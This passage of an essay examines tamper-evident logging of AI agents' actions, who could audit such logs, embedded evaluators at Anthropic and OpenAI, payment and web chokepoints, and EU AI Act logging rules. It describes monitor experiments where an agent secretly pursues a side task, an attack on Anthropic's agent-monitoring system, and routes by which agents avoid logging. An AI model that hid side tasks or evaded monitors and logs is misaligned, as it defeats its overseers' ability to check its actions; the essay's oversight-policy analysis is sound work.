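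Developers sometimes use "complete" in a narrower sense. PunkGo's completeness guarantee covers only actions that the agent submits and PunkGo accepts. PunkGo doesn't log attempts it rejects, although those could be the first sign of an attack.

**Sequence numbers** can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and task handoffs. Each recorder numbers its entries, so readers can spot a missing entry by the gap in the sequence. But an action that bypasses the recorder gets no number and leaves no gap. Readers also can't tell when the newest entries are missing, as in Shaw's crash test, unless someone outside knows the last number assigned.

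**Secure hardware** can make the recorder harder to tamper with. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program they are running, so an outsider could check that the retailer's recorder matches a published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this for the program that relays tool calls, but they haven't built it. They note that an attacker might still steal the hardware's key or bypass the program. The hardware also can't rule out a second agent that the retailer runs on another machine.

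**Comparing several incomplete logs** can give an estimate of how many actions are missing from all of them, using a method called capture-recapture. The simplest version uses two logs. Suppose one contains 80 refunds, the other contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 48 of the first log's 80, or 60%. If its 60 refunds are also 60% of all refunds, there were 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92, so about eight are missing from both.

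This method works only if each log loses entries independently. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), the method's estimated range included the true number about 95% of the time when the logs shared exact identifiers, but only 19% of the time when some kinds of action were more likely to go missing than others. A company that hides its worst mistakes would cause that problem. The method also needed a record of the state the agents left the system in. With only two activity logs, the range included the true number in 10 of 277 runs.

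For refunds, an auditor can avoid estimating by comparing the log with the bank's list of payments. For emails, the auditor can likewise use the mail server's records if the agent has no other way to send. For deleted files, the auditor may have only the retailer's backups. A file that the agent created on Monday morning and deleted that afternoon would not appear in a nightly backup, and the retailer could delete the backups too.

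## Choosing who reads agent logs that cannot be public

Certificate Transparency (CT) publishes every log entry, so the people who found Symantec's and Fina's bad certificates didn't need permission to look. An AI agent's log is usually too sensitive to publish. The retailer's entry for a €45 refund includes the customer's bank account and the email that the agent read before it paid. Other entries could contain a supplier's prices or a password that an employee pasted into a request. These entries reveal far more than the hostnames that some companies fought to keep out of the CT logs.

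A mandate for agent logs therefore has to choose the readers and decide what each one sees.

### What the retailer could publish instead

The retailer could keep its entries private and publish only its signed tree heads. If it published one every minute and a consumer group saved them, the retailer could not alter an old entry, or show one log to the customer and another to a court, without detection. A customer who disputes a refund could check the entry against a tree head that the consumer group saved months earlier.

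Anyone who doesn't hold an entry learns much less. A consistency proof would show them that the first 9,000 entries stayed the same as the log grew to 10,000. But they couldn't tell what the agents did, whether the entries are true, or whether any are missing.

A competitor could work out from the log's size alone how busy the agents were each hour. Publishing only one tree head a day would hide the hourly pattern, but it would also give the retailer up to a day to rewrite new entries before committing to them.

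Totals are more informative. Hicks describes a kind of Merkle tree in which each branch also commits to the sum of the values beneath it. The retailer could publish the total its agents refunded in March and use such a tree to prove that the figure matches the log, without revealing any single refund. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, might also show that every logged refund over €50 had a logged approval.

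For questions that can't be answered with such proofs, Hicks suggests letting designated auditors read the raw entries and giving the public a sanitised version that it can use to check the auditors' results. But if the retailer removes confidential details before it logs an entry, it can also remove incriminating ones, and the log will preserve only the edited version. The retailer should therefore commit to the full entry first and then sanitise a copy.

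### Why a hash can reveal a refund

Publishing the hash of each entry can reveal the entry, even though hashes look like random characters. An outsider can guess an entry, hash the guess and check whether the result matches the published hash.

Suppose a refund entry contains only an amount of up to €50, a four-digit order number and the time to the nearest second. There are 5,000 possible amounts, 10,000 order numbers and 86,400 seconds in a day, which makes 4.32 trillion combinations. A good gaming graphics card can make ten billion guesses a second, so it could try them all in about seven minutes.

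Keeping the leaf hashes private doesn't fully solve this. In the tree of eight entries, the inclusion proof for E5 contains h6, the hash of the neighbouring entry. A customer who receives proof that their refund was logged could therefore also receive the hash of a stranger's refund.

The usual remedy is to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. A 32-byte number makes guessing infeasible, and the retailer can disclose it when it needs to prove the entry's contents. But if the retailer loses the number, it can no longer prove anything about that entry. A dishonest retailer could pretend to have lost it, so a mandate would have to treat a missing number as a missing record.

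### Who could recognise a bad entry

A domain owner knows which certificates it ordered. For an agent's actions, several parties each have part of that knowledge.

| Reader | What it can see | What it would notice | Why it would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who set the task | Its own sessions | An action it never asked for | Its own money or reputation |
| The party the agent dealt with | Its side of the exchange | A payment that never arrived, or a message missing from the log | A dispute |
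| The deploying company | Everything it logged | Failures that cost it money or customers | Cost and liability |
| An outside evaluator | What the company agrees to show | Patterns across many sessions, and public claims that the evidence doesn't support | Its mission and reputation |
| A regulator | What the law lets it demand | Broken rules, and faults common to several companies | Its legal duty, often after a complaint |

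The user and the other party are the closest equivalents of a domain owner. The customer knows whether the €45 arrived and has a bank statement to prove it. The customer can also reveal a missing entry, which no reader can find from the log alone. But most people will check the log only after something goes wrong, and nobody will check it for many small faults.

Giving people access to their own entries also has risks. According to Hicks, impostors have used the European right to see one's own data to obtain other people's data. Companies can also use privacy as an excuse to resist disclosure, as Uber did when drivers wanted information about the system they worked under.

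The company deploying an agent sees the most and can act fastest. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company gave its own staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It had good reason to look for these failures because they were happening inside its own business. A company has less reason to look for harm to outsiders, and even less to publish what it finds.

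A regulator can demand records that a company would rather keep private, but it has few staff. The British office that audits police requests for telecommunications data inspects a limited number of sites. Even so, officials who are required to read the logs may provide better accountability than open publication. Hicks cites research by Ferry and Eckersley on English local authorities, which found that replacing formal audits with published datasets weakened accountability.

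### Reading 200 million entries a day

One million agents that each make 200 tool calls a day would produce 200 million log entries a day. All the CT logs together received about 15 million a day in 2022, though the number has probably risen since, because certificates now expire sooner.

Storage would be manageable. At 512 bytes each, the size in the Agent Flight Recorder prototype, a day's entries would fill about 102 gigabytes, plus any emails and documents the log preserved. Reading the entries would be harder. If a person spent ten seconds on each one, keeping up would take about 69,000 people working eight hours a day.

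Another AI model could do most of the reading. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes an experiment it ran. One model, the agent, worked on a software task, sometimes while also pursuing a different task, and a second model reviewed its actions and flagged any sign of the other task. The accuracy of the reviews depended on how strong the reviewer was compared with the agent. A company that upgraded its agents but kept its old reviewer might therefore catch less.

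Even small error rates become expensive at this scale. Suppose one entry in a million is bad, and the reviewing model catches 90% of those but also flags one harmless entry in 10,000. These rates are invented, and actual rates would depend on the agent and on what counts as bad. Each day the model would catch 180 of the 200 bad entries and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. At five minutes per alarm, the company would need about 210 people to check them.

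Reviewing whole sessions instead of individual tool calls would reduce false alarms. With 50 tool calls in each session, there would be four million sessions a day, and the same false-alarm rate would produce 400 false alarms. The reviewer would also see the context, which matters because a single refund rarely looks suspicious by itself.

Random sampling takes even less work, but it reliably finds only faults that affect many sessions. If people or models carefully examined a random 1% of sessions, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affected 300 sessions, but only a 1% chance of seeing a theft that happened once.

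An attacker may also target the reviewing system. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors agents inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and found several new vulnerabilities. Automated review can reduce how many logs people have to read, but someone outside the company needs to test it to find what it misses.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

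Both companies have begun letting outsiders read records that they won't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

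A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research and METR in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

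| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it may read | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
| METR | Recorded runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information. |
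| Transluce | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

These assessments focus on training and OpenAI's own use of its models, so they wouldn't cover the retailer's refund agent. Apollo Research's assessment comes closest to a review of agent logs from real work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether models try to undermine the company's controls during internal use.

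Transluce's terms with OpenAI are a useful example of how to handle logs that can't be public. All of Transluce's findings go unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also report publicly which records it asked for and which OpenAI refused to provide. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff.

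The evaluators have more freedom to publish than METR had in June 2026, when it tested the model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report on that test.

### What the first reviews revealed

METR's work at Anthropic shows what a private reader can add. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

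The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. People who read only the public report could hardly have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

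Readers still had to take most of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and describe the gaps in general terms. Redactions had mattered much less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

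A verifiable log could make redacted reports easier to trust. If a company committed to its records before evaluators arrived, the evaluators could check that nobody had altered the transcripts since. They could also publish hashes of the redacted evidence, protected by secret random numbers, so that a court or board could later confirm which records the evaluators had relied on.

### The dispute over wider access

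Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomed the November programme but argued that it fell short of this, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow scopes and couldn't read the company's internal messages. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". Someone who reads only agent logs would have the same problem, because the logs may record a failure without showing that staff knew about it for weeks.

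Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that testing a model shortly before its release, as evaluators used to do, is not enough. Some of the worst failures could happen earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Safety also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to warnings, which a test of the finished model does not reveal.

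OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a harm that customers could avoid if they knew about it.

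The strongest argument against wider access is security, since every new reader could leak the logs. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and had probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. The danger is greatest when evaluators take copies away. Anthropic and OpenAI make evaluators work on company equipment instead, so security is a better reason to restrict copying than to restrict what evaluators can read.

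Other critics doubt that access is the main problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the METR team arrived that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but unlike a bank, it can withdraw its evaluators' access. The company has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

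## Finding a party able to refuse unlogged agents

As of late 2026, no company can refuse unlogged AI agents the way Chrome refuses unlogged certificates. Card networks come closest for purchases, and the companies that serve the leading models could require logs for most of what those models do. But someone who runs an agent on an open-weight model on their own computer can avoid both.

The table applies the five conditions that made browsers an enforcement chokepoint. It assumes a rule requiring every agent action to have a receipt from a verifiable log. The ratings are judgements, and some would change if companies redesigned their products.

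| Candidate | Does nearly all use pass through it? | Can it check cheaply at the time? | Could it afford to refuse? | Are there few of them? | Would few others have to change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that serve models | Only for models they host | Yes | Doubtful, if acting alone | Yes, for the leading models | Yes |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Only for large operations | No | No | Yes | No |
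| Operating systems, browsers and app stores | Partly, on phones | Apps yes, actions no | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Tool-connection standards | No | Only if each tool checks | A standard can't refuse | Yes | No |
| Websites and services | Only for actions on their own sites | Yes, if the agent identifies itself | Not if it means refusing people too | No, but a few companies protect many sites | Partly |
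| Card networks | Only for card payments | Yes | Perhaps, in stages | Yes | Partly |
| Large buyers and insurers | Only for their suppliers or policyholders | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Browsers also had an advantage that the table doesn't show. When a browser refuses a forged certificate, it protects its own user. A company that refuses an unlogged agent often frustrates its own customer, who may have chosen not to keep a log. A shop or bank handling an agent's purchase has more reason to insist on a log, because it could lose money if the agent makes a mistake.

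### An order for flour

Suppose the bakery's owner wants an agent to buy flour whenever stocks run low, spending no more than €400 at a time. Mastercard says it is already working with partners in Australia and New Zealand on agents that choose from approved suppliers, place orders and start payments for businesses.

The owner first uses a leading AI company's agent service, which runs both the model and a web browser on the company's servers. Later the owner switches to an open-weight model running on the bakery's office computer. Neither agent sends anything to a verifiable log. Several parties could stop the order before the flour arrives.

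### The company that serves the model

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that a company that serves a model can already see all its inputs and outputs. The company could therefore write the log entry itself. When the flour agent tried to press the "buy" button, the company would save the entry, get a receipt and only then send the click. This makes it better placed than any other candidate to both create the record and hold back the action.

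The company has less control over customers who run their own agent program and only rent the model. It can log the action the model proposes, but it learns what happened next only from what the customer's program reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also notes that agents can write software that deals with outsiders. If the model writes a script that orders flour every month, the company's log would contain the script but none of the later orders.

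Refusing unlogged agents would be technically easy but could reduce a company's revenue, because many business customers want AI companies to keep less of their data. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes services that promised not to log what customers sent or received, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. These services could still monitor for abuse as it happened. A log of hashes protected by secret random numbers would ease the conflict, because the customer could keep the actual entries. Even then, the first company to require logging might lose customers to its competitors.

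Customers can also hide their identity by buying access to the model through a reseller. The company would still log their actions, but under the reseller's name.

### Cloud and chip suppliers

A cloud supplier knows who rents its machines and how much computing they use, but it doesn't normally inspect what their programs do, so it couldn't pick out one flour order from all the requests an AI company handles on those machines. It could refuse the order only by cutting off the whole company, and so losing a very large customer over one missing receipt. A chip maker has even less opportunity to refuse, since it usually sold the chip long before the order.

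Chan and colleagues consider having an auditor check that a cloud supplier runs only agents that meet certain safety standards. They warn that this could fail if many people modify agents and run them themselves.

Cloud suppliers could be more useful against large operations. Somebody who wants to run 100,000 agents on open-weight models will probably have to rent a lot of computing power, and *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that suppliers could help oversee deployments of that size. The flour agent needs only one good computer, so its operator wouldn't have to rent from a cloud supplier.

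### Operating systems, app stores and tool standards

An operating system can check who signed a program before running it, and an app store can reject an app. Apple and Google could require every agent app in their stores to keep a verifiable log. But they would check the app before its release, not each action it takes. The bakery's owner could also use the agent service in a web browser without installing the app.

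Blocking individual actions on a device would be harder, because an operating system can't reliably tell an agent from other software that clicks buttons for its user, such as screen readers for blind people. A crude block would break software that people depend on. On most desktop computers, the owner can also install programs from anywhere.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common format that agents use to call outside tools. No central operator handles every call. The November 2025 version recommends that the calling program log its tool use, but doesn't require it. A later version could add a field for a receipt, and tools could then reject calls without one, but each tool's owner would have to choose to enforce this. The Certificate Transparency standard likewise needed browsers to enforce it.

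Hood's proposed agent identity log also lets an agent qualify without being logged, because appearing in the log is only one of three ways to reach the same level of trust.

### The flour supplier's website

The supplier's website is in a stronger position, because the agent can't place an online order without it. A draft standard known as Web Bot Auth gives websites something to check. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

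1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs its request and includes that address.
3. The website fetches the keys, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the request has no signature, the website may refuse it and ask for one.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with one of those keys signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether the bakery's owner approved the order.

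The signature is also weak evidence of what the agent ordered. It must cover the website's name but can leave out the page and the contents of the request. Anyone who copied a signature that covers only the name could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator who wants stronger evidence can have the agent sign more of the request.

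The design could accommodate a log receipt, because a website can ask the agent to add information to the part it signs. The supplier could then check the log's signature on the receipt, much as a browser does.

Websites can leave the checking to a company that filters their traffic. The blog post *web-bot-auth* reports that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud service and Vercel already check signatures, and that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent. If a few filtering companies supported receipts, many small sites could start requiring them with little effort.

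Refusing agents that don't identify themselves is the hard part. Signing is voluntary under Web Bot Auth, and an operator with a bad reputation can set up a new address. An unsigned agent can also pass for a person using a browser. Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, tend to be unreliable. If the flour supplier refused everyone without a signature, it would turn away its human customers.

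A website could instead offer agents a separate entrance with a simpler interface and higher request limits. Chan and colleagues warned that encouraging agents to use such entrances could be urgent, because agents at the time struggled with pages designed for people but might soon improve. Once an agent can use those pages easily, its owner has less reason to choose an entrance that requires a log.

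### The card network

Card networks are the candidate most like browsers. A few networks carry most card payments and already set rules that banks and shops must follow.

Visa's scheme for agents works rather like a root store. According to VentureBeat, an agent must pass Visa's vetting before it gets a signing key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells shops to check the signature on an agent's requests. According to Visa's announcement of the scheme, the signature also indicates that the agent wants to buy a particular product or learn more about it. Visa could approve only agents whose operators keep a verifiable log, and shops could carry on checking the same signatures.

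Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) checks each purchase more closely. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops secure sign-in standards. PPC Land reports that on 28 April 2026 the alliance announced two working groups on agents and payments.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are signed proofs that an agent may buy or pay for something. The flour agent could use them while the owner is asleep:

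1. The owner sets the limits in advance, such as flour from this supplier for up to €400, and approves them on a screen that no AI model controls. The signed approval names the agent's public key.
2. The supplier sends the agent a signed list of the goods and prices.
3. The agent signs one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. Both contain a hash that ties them to the supplier's list.
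4. The company that holds the owner's card details checks the payment mandate against the limits. Only if it passes does the company release what the agent needs to pay.
5. The supplier checks the purchase mandate and completes the sale. The agent receives signed receipts for the purchase and the payment.

If the agent tries to spend €4,000, the check in the fourth step fails and the agent can't pay. Ordinary software, not a language model, refuses the payment when the agent attempts it.

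But AP2 checks whether the owner authorised the purchase, not whether anyone logged it. Its receipts show whether the shop or payment company accepted a mandate, but they don't confirm that a log will record it. AP2 doesn't say how long the parties must keep their evidence either. But it lets others define new kinds of limit, so a network could create one that required a receipt from a log. A payment without that receipt would then fail, just as a payment over the spending limit does.

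The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* contains the most explicit requirement to refuse. Once an online shop and the agent's platform have both declared support for mandates, the shop must reject any order that lacks one, and neither side may return to an ordinary checkout. But the rule is optional for platforms, which can avoid it by not declaring support. Langley wanted certificate logging to be compulsory because few websites had adopted an earlier optional protection.

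Of these schemes, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is the closest to a log. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. Each party sees only the details it needs. Mastercard planned to build this into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines what the user allowed and Verifiable Intent supplies the evidence.

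| Scheme | What a successful check shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Somebody with a published key signed the request | Who runs the agent, or whether it had permission |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa approved signed the request | Whether the operator keeps a complete log |
| AP2 | The owner approved the purchase or set limits that allow it | What else the agent did |
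| Verifiable Intent | What the owner authorised | What the agent did outside the purchase |

A card network that refuses payments loses fees and annoys shops, but it could start with a milder penalty. In 2015, the American card networks made shops without chip readers bear the cost of some counterfeit-card fraud. They could similarly make whoever sent an unlogged agent lose payment disputes by default. Like the loss of Chrome's badge, this would put pressure on operators without blocking anyone.

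The bakery's owner can avoid the agent schemes by giving the agent the card number and letting it fill in the ordinary payment form. They can also have it order on account and pay the invoice by bank transfer. Agents are also starting to pay for things outside online shops. Visa (2026) announced support for the Machine Payments Protocol, which agents can use to buy computing power or pay for individual requests to a data service. A logging rule written for shop checkouts wouldn't cover those payments.

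### Large buyers and insurers

A supermarket chain that sells the bakery's bread could require its suppliers to log what their agents do. An insurer could require the same before covering losses that agents cause. Neither takes part in the flour order, so they can't stop it. But if the agent orders 20,000 kilograms instead of 200, the insurer can refuse to pay for the mistake without a log. That would give the owner a reason to keep one from the start.

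These parties lose relatively little by refusing an unlogged agent. A large buyer can usually find another supplier, and an insurer loses only the premium. Chan and colleagues expect strong demand for certified agents in government and in regulated fields such as health, where software often already has to meet quality standards.

The main danger is a worthless certificate. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't. An insurer could make the same mistake by accepting a certificate for an agent's log without testing the log.

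### The same order from the office computer

Now the owner downloads an open-weight model, runs it on the office computer and connects it to a free agent program. The table assumes each party wants to enforce a logging rule.

| Party | Could it stop the hosted agent? | Could it stop the agent on the office computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Yes, by holding back the next action | No, it isn't involved |
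| Cloud or chip supplier | Only by cutting off the whole service | No |
| Operating system or app store | It could reject the app, but the owner could use the website | Not if the owner can install any program |
| Tool standard | No | No |
| Flour supplier | Yes, if the agent signs its requests | Only if the agent identifies itself, or if the supplier refuses all unsigned visitors |
| Card network | Yes, if the agent pays through an agent scheme | Only if the agent pays through an agent scheme |
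| Large buyer or insurer | No, but it can end the contract or reject a claim | No, but it can end the contract or reject a claim |

The office agent can use the official route too. AP2 doesn't depend on the agent's model, so an owner with a suitable payment provider could approve a flour budget and get valid mandates for a local agent. If a network then required a log receipt, it could refuse the office agent as easily as the hosted one.

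The problem is that an agent can also order unofficially, by filling in the ordinary order form with the owner's card number, and the supplier can't tell it from a person buying flour. Browsers could refuse certificates without receipts because the rule covered every new certificate from a public certificate authority. A supplier can't refuse every order without an agent receipt, because people buying flour for themselves will never have one.

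The insurer's position doesn't change when the owner switches models, because its power comes from a contract with the bakery, which applies wherever the model runs. That makes insurance a useful supplement for businesses with something to lose, though it comes too late to stop a bad order.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The closest working example of the refusal that a logging mandate needs is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's security engineers described the design in June 2024:

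1. Apple records a hash of each release of the server software in a public append-only log, and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software and signs a statement of what is running.
3. The iPhone checks that the statement matches an entry in the log.
4. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

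If Apple, or an intruder, ran unlisted software on a server, iPhones would refuse to send it any data.

However, researchers can use the log to find out which program handles requests, but not what it did with a particular one. The log contains no entry for a user's question or the model's answer. Apple designed the servers to delete a user's data after answering and to release only limited technical records.

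The log is useful only if they also examine the software. transparency.dev compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras whose footage nobody watches. A listed release with a dangerous flaw would pass the iPhone's check as easily as one without.

Apple could impose this rule because it controls both ends of the connection. It makes the phones, their operating system, the server chips and the server software, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else. The service was also new, so there were no older servers to exempt. Within that closed system, all five conditions hold. The flour supplier controls its own website but not its customers' computers.

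The design still suggests a way to connect software with behaviour. Suppose a public log listed an agent program that always saves a record before it acts, and the owner's hardware could prove it was running that program. The supplier could then accept agent orders only from that program.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes part of such a system, with a working prototype. The proposal combines a biometric check of the agent's operator, a blockchain registry of identities, and a zero-knowledge proof of which program ran. But the owner could still run a second, unlisted program that places orders through the ordinary website.

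### What partial refusal could achieve

Supporters of partial chokepoints can argue that the most important actions usually need someone else's cooperation. An agent can't move money without a payment company, trade shares without a broker or book a flight without an airline, and each of those parties could ask for a receipt. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan et al. (2024) likewise consider identifiers most justified where an AI system can have a large effect on the world, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people. They add that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do.

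Partial enforcement was useful for certificates too. Even the threat of losing a badge was enough to get Symantec's google.com precertificate logged.

Many harmful actions will also come from businesses that aren't trying to hide. The retailer whose agent refunds a stranger probably uses a mainstream model and an ordinary payment service. If the payment service required a verifiable log, the retailer would most likely keep one, and the customer would have evidence in a dispute. *Visibility into AI Agents* argued in 2024 that companies serving models probably account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. In late 2026, the strongest models were still available only through such companies.

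This is a good case for starting with payments and hosted models. It holds even if some agents don't comply, as long as the covered actions are worth recording. But if a logging rule makes hosted agents slow, expensive or less private, honest owners will also have a reason to move to local models, and the rule will cover less each year.

### Who would remain outside

Critics can point to the people most likely to do serious harm. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attacks by AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise since September. The attackers combined widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers can use an open model without involving any model company,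 and if they go through a reseller, the company may be recording their actions under the wrong name.

Martin writes that Artex, the most prominent of the hacking programs, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

An intruder also doesn't need the target's cooperation as a buyer does. The flour supplier can refuse an order without a receipt only if its website checks every order properly. Attackers look for places where a system fails to check, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected database connection, and requiring receipts at the checkout wouldn't close those gaps.

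Some serious attackers use models that a company can monitor. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes an Anthropic report on a state-sponsored group that used MCP to turn Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into an autonomous attack tool. The firm cautions that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Logs kept by model companies would therefore help investigate some attacks but would probably miss many of the most skilled attackers.

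The NCSC's findings also suggest that agent logs are the wrong tool for stopping these attacks. According to Martin, the agency found that the attackers weren't exploiting any new weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The hacking programs are also noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now. A company worried about Artex would do better to fix its own systems and monitor its network than to rely on attackers to log their actions. A mandate can still be worthwhile for purchases and refunds, but its supporters shouldn't promise that it will stop criminals.

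Private systems are a harder problem for supporters of partial chokepoints, because the owner may be a large, law-abiding company. When the retailer's agent deletes a file from the retailer's own server, no bank or supplier is involved that could demand a receipt. The same is true when a company's agents rank job applicants or change its safety records, if the company runs the model itself. An AI company can also use its most capable model internally for months before any customer has access to it. Nobody outside these companies can refuse the action, so a government that wants a record has to require the company to keep one.

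## Writing a legal duty to log

A law can cover agents that no outside company can block, but it is enforced far more slowly than a browser's rules. Chrome immediately blocks a site without valid receipts, wherever the user is. A regulator has to discover that a log is missing, open a case, prove the breach and perhaps defend its decision in court, while the agent keeps working. It can also act only against companies within its jurisdiction.

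Unlike browsers, regulators can demand an explanation from a company and fine it for giving a false one. Browsers rejected the faulty certificates of late 2025 but couldn't make the certificate authorities (CAs) explain them.

### The logging articles of the EU's AI Act

The general logging duty in the EU's AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists laws on products that can contain AI, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk. The retailer's refund agent and the bakery's flour agent probably wouldn't, since neither refunds nor shopping is on the lists.

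Three articles divide up the work:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the events must help people to spot risks and major modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
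- **Article 26(6)** puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out.

The period can be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it.

The Act lists specific contents for only one kind of log. A system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, must record when each use started and ended, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the Act sets no such minimum for credit scoring or any other Annex III use. A lender could log enough to satisfy Article 12 and still be unable to say which document or tool call led its agent to reject an applicant.

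Legislators also didn't write these articles with agents in mind. Mahale searched the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping and found no mention of agents. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify a log of an agent's session. The 2026 amendments do mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

### Later dates and short memories

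None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The official reason, quoted by Mahale, was that the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

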